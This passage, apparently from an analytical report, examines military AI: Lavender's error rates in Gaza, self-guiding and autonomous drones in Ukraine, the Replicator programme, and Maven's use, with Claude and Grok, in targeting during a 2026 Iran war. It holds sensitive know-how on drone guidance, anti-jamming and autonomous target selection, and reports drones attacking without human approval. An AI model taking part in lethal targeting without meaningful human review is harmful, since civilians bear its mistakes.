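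The 90% figure applies only to the threshold in force when the staff took the sample. An officer told Abraham that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. To use invented numbers, if the original threshold marked 20,000 people with 10% errors and a lower one added 17,000 with 30% errors, the longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. The relevant error rate for the added people would be 30%, because the army would not have attacked them under the old threshold.

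The definition of a militant matters just as much. Abraham's article describes the 90% in one place as Lavender's accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas, and in another as its accuracy in identifying members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without fighting. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. If one in ten of the people they counted as correct were civilians, the error rate would be 19% instead of 10%.

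Even when Lavender correctly identifies a militant, the strike can still hit someone else. One senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had handed their phones to another person. Listening for a man's voice could reveal that a phone had passed to a militant's wife, but not to his son. In one case, the target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the house. Two other families were in the building. If 90% of marked men were militants and, independently, 80% of targets were at home when struck, 72% of strikes would hit a militant.

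The army could have measured the error rate. In previous wars, it checked after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. Officers told Abraham that the army dropped these checks for junior targets to save time. Mistakes in those strikes would therefore not have changed anyone's estimate of the error rate.

### The IDF's denial and the later evidence

In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of people the army may attack and cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, another officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The account gives no error rate. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the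 IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

That last statement is hard to reconcile with a recording Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The colonel described a machine that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and said that his unit set the threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing another system, but the lecture shows that Israeli intelligence had used this kind of scoring by May 2021.

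The rest of the dispute is mostly about practice, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts can be true, since an army can require an independent check and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The think tank RUSI, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, found that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but noted that outsiders could not fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

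Later work has added witnesses and legal analysis but no independent measurement of the 90% figure. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary, which is based on interviews with 24 soldiers, and write that in many cases the target was absent. The film has four times as many witnesses as the 2024 article, but it is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony.

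In April 2024, United Nations experts criticised the reported use of AI in destroying homes in Gaza, as *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) notes. A UN commission later described Israel's campaign as genocide, which Israel denies. That finding covers the whole campaign and does not establish how often Lavender was wrong. Human Rights Watch raised Israel's digital tools again in a briefing for UN talks on military AI in June 2026.

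### Pressure without a rival system

The first-mover argument does not apply to Lavender because Hamas was not about to deploy a similar system, so Israel had nothing to gain by being first or lose by being second. The pressure to deploy it came from commanders and politicians who wanted more targets.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Many were buildings, for which the army had a separate system called the Gospel, so the total does not measure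 Lavender's use.

Delay can be harmful even without a rival system, because a militant who survives may kill soldiers or civilians. One officer defended the 10% error rate on these grounds, saying there was no time in war to build a case against every target. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day, which would have been a serious delay for an army about to send troops into Gaza.

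But the officers' own remarks suggest that waiting would have done little harm for many individual targets. One called the junior militants "garbage targets". Others said the army would not drop an expensive guided bomb on them or use an officer's time to verify who they were. If the army did not consider a target worth an hour's work, delaying the strike by an hour could hardly have posed a grave danger. The army could also have checked the highest-ranking or most dangerous people first and left the rest until it had time.

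Lowering the threshold on quiet days is even harder to justify, because running out of targets does not reduce the probability that the alarm rule requires. If commanders demand a fixed number of strikes, the threshold drops until the system supplies enough targets, and the error rate can rise without anyone deciding that a higher rate is acceptable.

Fear of another enemy apparently led the army to cut back its strikes, the opposite of what the race models predict. One officer said that mass strikes on junior militants ended early because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other officers said American pressure was part of the reason.

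### When civilians bear the cost

Suppose that killing a militant would save v lives on the attacker's side, on average. The person in the house is a militant with probability p, and b other people are there, all civilians. A strike kills those b people and, with probability 1 − p, a wrongly identified person as well. Let w be the weight the attacker gives to a civilian life on the other side, where 1 means the same as a life on its own side. The strike saves more than it costs, in the attacker's view, when

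v > w × (b + 1 − p) / p

An officer gave Abraham the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. With p at 90%, the table shows how many lives on its own side an attacker would have to expect to save by killing the militant.

| Weight given to a civilian life | At home with ten civilians | Away from other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If civilian lives count fully, very few junior militants could be dangerous enough to justify a strike at home, but many more could if civilian lives count for a tenth as much. If civilian lives count for nothing, the error rate stops mattering, and the only reason not to strike is the price of the bomb. One officer came close to this reasoning when he said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on the police and civil defence workers whom Lavender marked, because they did not really endanger soldiers.

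By the same calculation, a more accurate Lavender would not have prevented most of the harm. A hundred strikes like the one in the table's first column would kill 90 militants, 10 wrongly marked people and 1,000 others. With perfect identification, they would still kill the 1,000 others. Perfect identification would lower the number of lives a strike had to save only from 11.2 to 10, while waiting until a militant was away from other people would lower it about a hundredfold. Ben Daniel makes the related argument that precision can increase total harm if it leads an army to carry out more strikes.

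Some of the harm also falls on the attacker. The senior officer who supplied many of the details told Abraham that bereaved families would make it easier for Hamas to recruit, leaving Israelis less secure in the long run. But that harm comes years later, and an officer choosing tonight's targets is unlikely to give it much weight. When Patriot shot down an American aircraft, the US Air Force could demand that the batteries not fire without its permission, but the people living near Lavender's targets had no such power over the Israeli army.

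### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict does not let an army set w at zero. It imposes three duties on anyone planning an attack:

- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such.
- Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

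The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. Israel has not joined the treaty, but the IDF says its procedures cover all three.

The IDF regards members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets even when they are not fighting, and an officer who criticised the strikes agreed. The fact that a militant is at home therefore does not settle whether a strike is lawful. The treaty requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt triggers this rule. No army could fight if it had to be certain about every target, so a 10% error rate does not automatically violate the duty of distinction. Human analysts make mistakes too, and the senior officer trusted the statistics over a soldier who had just lost a friend.

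Precaution is harder to satisfy because the duty to verify applies to each attack, while the 90% figure describes the whole list. An army that knows one in ten people on its list is wrong has a reason to look more closely at every one of them. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds, but the Israeli army put marked men under surveillance and waited for them to come home, and it could have used some of that time to check who they were. A 90% match may be a good reason to investigate someone, which is how the IDF says it uses the database, but it does not justify killing him when a feasible check could still reveal a mistake. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, a summary of a legal study, likewise concludes that compliance requires slower decisions and thorough human review.

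Proportionality requires a judgement about what a particular strike would achieve and whom it would harm. The officers said that the same fixed civilian limit applied to every junior militant. The IDF denies this and says it assesses each strike individually. Fixed limits can be a safeguard if they force commanders to seek permission for more harmful strikes. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special approval from the head of US Central Command, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero. A limit of 15 or 20 that officers could use without further justification would instead make harmful strikes easier to approve.

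The army's estimates of civilian harm had a similar weakness, according to the officers. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half had left, a house for ten counted as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so the house might hold ten people or none. A limit of five would allow the attack in either case. The estimate would also be too low wherever displaced families had moved in, and one officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

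Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. Their conclusion depends heavily on whether the officers accurately described how the army used it. If analysts actually examined each person independently and commanders weighed each strike, the database's error rate would matter much less.

Even then, an army that carries out 10,000 strikes, each 90% likely to have the right person, should expect to attack the wrong person in about 1,000 of them. Ben Daniel argues that the law cannot deal with these cumulative errors because it examines attacks one at a time. But Geairon (2026), writing for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, argues that precaution and proportionality also require armies to anticipate cumulative harm, including damage to the infrastructure civilians depend on.

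The words "feasible" and "excessive" leave commanders wide discretion. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock says the words' meaning develops through practice and AI can influence how commanders use this discretion. If officers grow used to approving a target in 20 seconds, an hour's investigation may come to seem unreasonable, even when they have time.

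## Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia attack each other's troops and vehicles with small drones that a pilot steers by radio, and both sides jam the radio signals. Both have responded with software that can steer a drone the last stretch to its target after the pilot loses contact, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The software makes mistakes, but piloted drones fail often too. Each side faces an enemy that is already using the technology, whereas Israel faced no enemy with a system comparable to Lavender.

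### Why piloted drones often miss

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its front camera. It carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive and explodes when it reaches its target. The best available figures on how these drones perform without self-guiding software come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025.

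In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. In about 10%, it hit the target but didn't explode. Enemy jamming brought the drone down in 31% of sorties, and Ukraine's own jamming did so in about 3%. At least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones. The success rate drops to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming.

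Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, explains why a drone's radio link tends to fail when the pilot most needs it. Soldiers protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also cut the signal as the drone descends. Even when the link works, a delay of two to three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

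A pilot can avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. But Jajcay reports that a drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that the cable can snag.

### How the software guides a drone

The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and then selects it on the screen. In a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a truck. One algorithm follows the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The drone continues to the target even if it loses its link to the pilot.

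To beat a jammer, the pilot has to select the target while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. According to CSIS, early systems could recognise targets from about 300 metres, barely beyond the reach of a portable jammer. By 2025 the average recognition distance in combat was about 1 km. Another system, VGI-9, also holds the drone's height, speed and direction steady, which helps it cross a jammed area before the pilot has found a target.

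The guidance software can lose the target. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels, which changes when a vehicle drives into shadow or under trees. Newer ones try to recognise the vehicle itself. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which rain blurred a self-guided drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

The drone can also reach the wrong object. If the pilot selects an inflatable tank, good tracking makes the drone more likely to hit it. If the drone reaches a real tank, it may not strike a weak point where a hit would destroy it. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, which is long enough for someone to walk up to the target.

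### How far to trust the hit rates

The most widely quoted figure comes from Bondar's CSIS study, which reports that self-guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed in interviews that these numbers were correct, but Bondar did not get them from a trial. The companies have an interest in a high number, and Bondar later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

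Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) highlighted another line from the study, that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is roughly the same claim, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, has cited a rise from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade that used the company's products.

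Jajcay's figures allow a rough check of the claimed success rates. If software had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had then done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. Even if every drone had reached its target, the rate could not have risen much above 80%, because nearly a fifth of the drones that reached their targets failed to explode. The higher claims may therefore include drones that reached the target but did not explode.

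They may also leave out drones that crash before the pilot selects a target. If 100 drones take off, 40 crash before that point, and 48 of the other 60 hit their targets, the success rate is 80% counted from target selection but 48% counted from take-off.

Jajcay's own count covers one team in one of the sectors of the front with the heaviest fighting. CSIS reports that FPV missions typically succeed only 10–15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. The software may therefore help a weak pilot much more than a strong one. None of these figures comes from a comparison in which the same teams flew both self-guiding and manually piloted drones in the same place.

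Later reports at least support the claim that the software works against jamming. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away and said the hit would have been impossible without the added guidance. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the software has largely solved the problem Jajcay described.

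### The cost of a hit

Jajcay estimates that a sortie uses about $500 of equipment, and the Kyiv Independent reports that The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $70. The average cost of a hit is the cost of a sortie divided by the success rate.

| Drone | Success rate | Basis for the rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 15% | Middle of the range in CSIS | $3,330 |
| Piloted | 43% | Count by Jajcay | $1,160 |
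| With software | 62% | The same count without losses to enemy jamming | $920 |
| With software | 75% | Middle of the range in CSIS | $760 |

The module adds 14% to the cost of a sortie, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a relative 14%, from 43% to 49% for a team like Jajcay's or from 15% to about 17% for a weaker one. An army can therefore decide to buy it without knowing whether the true success rate with the module is 60% or 80%.

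Cheaper drone hits are not always useful. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck. Even at $760 per drone hit, a mortar crew that needs seven shells or fewer is cheaper, because a shell costs less than $100. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a former Ukrainian defence minister's statement that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, but this figure does not measure what each strike achieves. RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes the country's stronger defence more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to drones alone.

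### Why deploying early made sense

The break-even figures also give a tolerated failure rate of about 51% for a team whose piloted drones fail 57% of the time, and about 83% for one whose piloted drones fail 85% of the time. Rates this high would be unacceptable for a system that fires at aircraft, but here a failure usually wastes a few hundred dollars of equipment, and the army would otherwise fly drones that fail even more often.

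Ukraine also knew that its rival would deploy, because Russia was already adding similar software. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. If Ukraine had held back, it would have lost more soldiers without giving Russia a reason to hold back as well. In the payoff table, this means that l was large and Russia had already chosen to deploy.

Some advocates rely on a forecast instead. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports a warning from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, that the country has less than two years to master AI drone warfare. This argument is weaker because it depends on how soon drones that coordinate with each other will become practical. When CSIS published its study, Ukraine had tried such drones only in small experiments.

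Drone makers also learned things from use at the front that they could not have learned on a test range. Video from the pilot's feed or a reconnaissance drone can often show within minutes whether a strike has worked. Ukrainian companies use small AI models that they can retrain quickly on new footage, for instance when Russia introduces a different decoy. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how fast battlefield technology is changing, so a year of careful testing might have measured performance against jammers that Russia had since replaced.

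Ukraine first deployed AI in only a small share of its drones. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Axe, FPV drones did not receive the software on a large scale until 2025.

### When the drone chooses the target

Some self-guiding drones can only follow a target that a person has picked out. In 2026 Ukraine expanded its use of larger drones that navigate and find targets themselves. *ШІ проти ворожого тилу*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, reports the Defence Ministry's description of drones that strike up to 200 km behind the front. An onboard computer navigates without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Near the target area, the software takes control, looks for the shape of a particular kind of equipment, such as a radar, locks on to it and dives.

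The ministry says this software can ignore decoys by checking their shape, texture and heat, but it gives no error rate. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says such drones can recognise dozens of categories of military object and that operators set the parameters before launch. Ukraine says strikes using AI have risen tenfold in 2026.

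Recognising who is in a vehicle is much harder than recognising the type of vehicle. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Most of the available training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. One Ukrainian system can identify civilian cars and minivans as types of target, presumably because soldiers use them too, but classifying the vehicle does not identify the people inside.

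This problem is worse far from the front, where a smaller share of vehicles are military. Suppose the software selects 95% of the military vehicles it examines and wrongly selects 2% of the civilian ones. On a front-line road where 90 out of 100 vehicles are military, almost all the vehicles it selects are military. On a road well behind the front where only 5 out of 100 are military, about 29% of the vehicles it selects are civilian.

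Such a mistake is far worse than wasting a drone. Many of the roads within range are in occupied parts of Ukraine, so the victims could be Ukrainian citizens. Hit rates from the front measure how often drones reached targets that pilots had selected, so they can't be used to estimate this risk. The legal duty to verify a target is also harder to meet if nobody sees the target before the drone attacks.

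The case for letting drones choose their targets is stronger for interceptors, which attack other drones with nobody aboard. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates of up to 95% for AI-assisted interceptors. Patriot missile systems shot down friendly planes in 2003, so interceptors would still need a reliable way to avoid crewed aircraft.

Ukraine may already have let drones find and attack targets without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones cut their radio links and did this in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the drone, as quoted by UNITED24 Media. After the test, operators sent other drones to look and found that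 the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for it. Defence Ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an attack. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that drones in general still need significant pilot involvement.

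The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's finding that Russia, too, has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. Neither report is certain, but either could lead the opposing side to stop requiring human approval. Small Wars Journal notes that disputed claims can affect what armies buy long before anyone has established the facts.

The lessons that justified early deployment also become less reliable at this point. A drone that sends back no video leaves little evidence of what it attacked or why. Another drone can photograph a burnt-out van afterwards, but the picture may not show whether the driver was a soldier. If investigators record every destroyed vehicle as a success, retraining on those records could teach the software to repeat its mistakes.

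### Spread beyond the front

The software would suit an armed group for the same reasons it appeals to Ukraine. It is cheap, and much of it builds on free, publicly available programs. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, while the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow copying, but an enemy can reproduce the hardware within weeks.

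Piloted FPV drones have spread beyond Ukraine. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* cites a report of an FPV attack on an American base in Iraq in March 2026. Self-guiding software would make jamming a much weaker defence for such a base, though the attack is not evidence that the attackers had it. Knowledge gained in Ukraine is also moving abroad through legal channels. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI for other drones.

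Launching many drones at a distant city also endangers people far from any battlefield. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, cites two anonymous sources who described a plan to ground flights around Moscow and put pressure on the Russian elite. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed. In a raid on that scale, a software flaw could affect a thousand drones at once.

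### Replicator and the war that had not started

In 2023 the US Defense Department launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025. The department wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers in a possible Pacific war. Like Ukraine, it reasoned that a rival made delay dangerous, but the United States and China were at peace.

Replicator missed its target. A Congressional Research Service review found that the department had fielded only hundreds of drones by the deadline, according to WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first phase until mid-2025, agreed that troops had received hundreds but said thousands more were on contract. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had succeeded in its larger aim of changing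 how the department buys weapons. That may be true, but the department would still have been short of drones if a war had begun that August.

DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that several of the drones chosen by the Pentagon had repeatedly failed in tests. In one Pacific exercise, drones from different makers sometimes struggled to coordinate when they were out of the operator's sight. The department moved the programme to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, to speed it up before a 2027 deadline. Asia Times cites a Reuters report of similar trouble with the Navy's drone boats, including software failures, a collision and a capsized support vessel.

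The failure rate cannot be calculated from these failures because the reports do not say how many tests each drone passed. But testing did reveal the faults before anyone depended on the drones in combat. An army that had skipped the tests to meet the deadline would have had more drones but less reason to trust them.

The argument from rivalry was also weaker than in Ukraine. If there is a 5% chance that war will begin during a year's delay, the expected loss from the delay is 5% of the loss from entering that war unprepared. Ukraine was already at war, so it had to count the whole loss. Failures also cost more, since one of the American weapons, the Switchblade, costs around $100,000, about 200 times as much as one of Jajcay's sorties.

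The United States also lacked an enemy that was trying to defeat its drones every day. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, and when it sent the X2 to Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build a more resistant model. The Pentagon can use these lessons, but software trained over Ukrainian fields may perform differently over the Pacific.

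There is still a good argument for preparing in peacetime. Steckler warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to build factories, find alternatives to Chinese parts and retrain troops. Those preparations take years and would be useful whichever drone the country chose. Buying a large stock of one design is riskier, because enemy countermeasures may make it obsolete before the war starts. Steckler also recommends modernising the Pentagon's testing instead of cutting it, since soldiers will not use drones they don't trust.

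During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon successfully rushed mine-resistant vehicles to its troops. Casualties among their occupants were about 75% lower than in Humvees, according to the Belfer Center. The programme overlapped testing with production, as the missile defence programme had, but it used only proven technology.

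## Project Maven, from drone video to the 2026 war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help intelligence analysts search drone video. By 2026, software that grew out of it was helping commanders find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. The United States used it against more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That day, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

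### Software that was worse than the analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Analysts typically spent 16 hours a day looking at it, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Some footage was never watched, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven's engineers built software to scan the video and alert analysts to objects worth a closer look. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which makes software for combining data, took over.

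The journalist Katrina Manson said in an interview republished by techyes that early users did not believe in the AI and found its displays distracting. The Pentagon sent engineers to work beside the users and improved the software as they used it. Stanley contrasts this with older programmes that kept users at a distance and often delivered products that were already obsolete.

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) repeats these figures, which Air Force Times traces to a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures cover old software and one kind of target, so they are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026.

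Even at 60%, the software could have been useful. Suppose analysts have time to watch a quarter of the video and spot 84% of the tanks in it. They find 21% of all the tanks. If the software scans everything and flags 60% of the tanks, and analysts recognise 84% of those, they find about 50%. In snow, where the software flags 30%, they would find about 25%. The software helps if analysts could otherwise watch less than 60% of the video, or less than 30% in snow.

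This calculation assumes that analysts have time to check everything the software flags. That depends on how often it mistakes something else for a tank, which the 60% figure does not measure. Such mistakes wasted analysts' time when Maven only sorted video, but they could kill people once commanders began using its output to plan strikes.

When a military improves an AI system while using it, the system's early mistakes can also harm people near its targets. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time.

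### From a box on a screen to a strike

In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took charge of the models that recognise objects. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley now heads, paid for Palantir's software and managed the functions that handle text.

That software, the Maven Smart System, displays intelligence on a map. When one of the models finds a possible target, the software draws a yellow box around it. The user can select the target, see which aircraft or missiles are in range, compare their travel times and fuel needs, order the strike and watch the result. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

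In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson reports that Maven raised the number of targets the United States could handle in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that later improvements raised it to as many as 5,000. These figures do not measure how many of the targets were correct.

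The system grew from over 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary decided to give the system a permanent place in the budget and moved its oversight to Stanley's office. By then every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

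### Mistakes in intelligence reports

Parts of the US intelligence community also use Maven, and the software now handles text as well as images. Since late 2024, Palantir has offered Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, on the government's classified networks. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, have it summarise documents, or use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections from the image models.

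Analysts are responsible for checking the labels that Maven puts on images, and CSIS describes this as quick and straightforward. Much less is public about how they check its written summaries, which is a harder task. If a model condenses 200 reports into a page and leaves out the only one that mentions a school, an analyst could compare every sentence on the page with its source and find no mistake. To notice the omission, someone would have to read the 200 reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

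Language models can also invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. But that test dates from 2025 and asks models to answer from memory, so it is a poor estimate of how often a current model would misstate a document it has been given.

When a weapon misses, the harm is immediate and usually visible, while a mistake in an intelligence report may do no harm for years. Analysts therefore have time to correct it, but they may also copy it into other reports and databases, where each repetition makes it look more reliable. If the mistake reaches a target list, a more accurate missile is more likely to destroy the wrong building.

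### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). According to Kane and Chaudhry, the campaign opened at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He said in the same statement that coordinating targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. He did not explain which steps now take seconds, and neither comparison shows how long anyone spent checking a target.

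Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff get through large numbers of reports and that people decide what to strike. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as generating a target, since a model can greatly affect what gets bombed by moving a site to the top of a list, even if it didn't add the site to the list.

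At least one language model besides Claude was involved. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

For fixed targets such as bases, people make decisions at several stages. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process from interviews with former military leaders. Over decades, intelligence staff have built a list of possible targets, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. AI mostly helps with moving or previously unidentified targets.

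Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, CNN reported. Outsiders have little means of checking this. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The military may not be able to tell from its own records either. After American strikes in Iraq in 2024, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*.

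### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the building had once been part of the base, but that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and satellite images showed new entrances and an outdoor play area.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Just Security notes that the weapons were Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States is known to use among the countries in the war. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to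 believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

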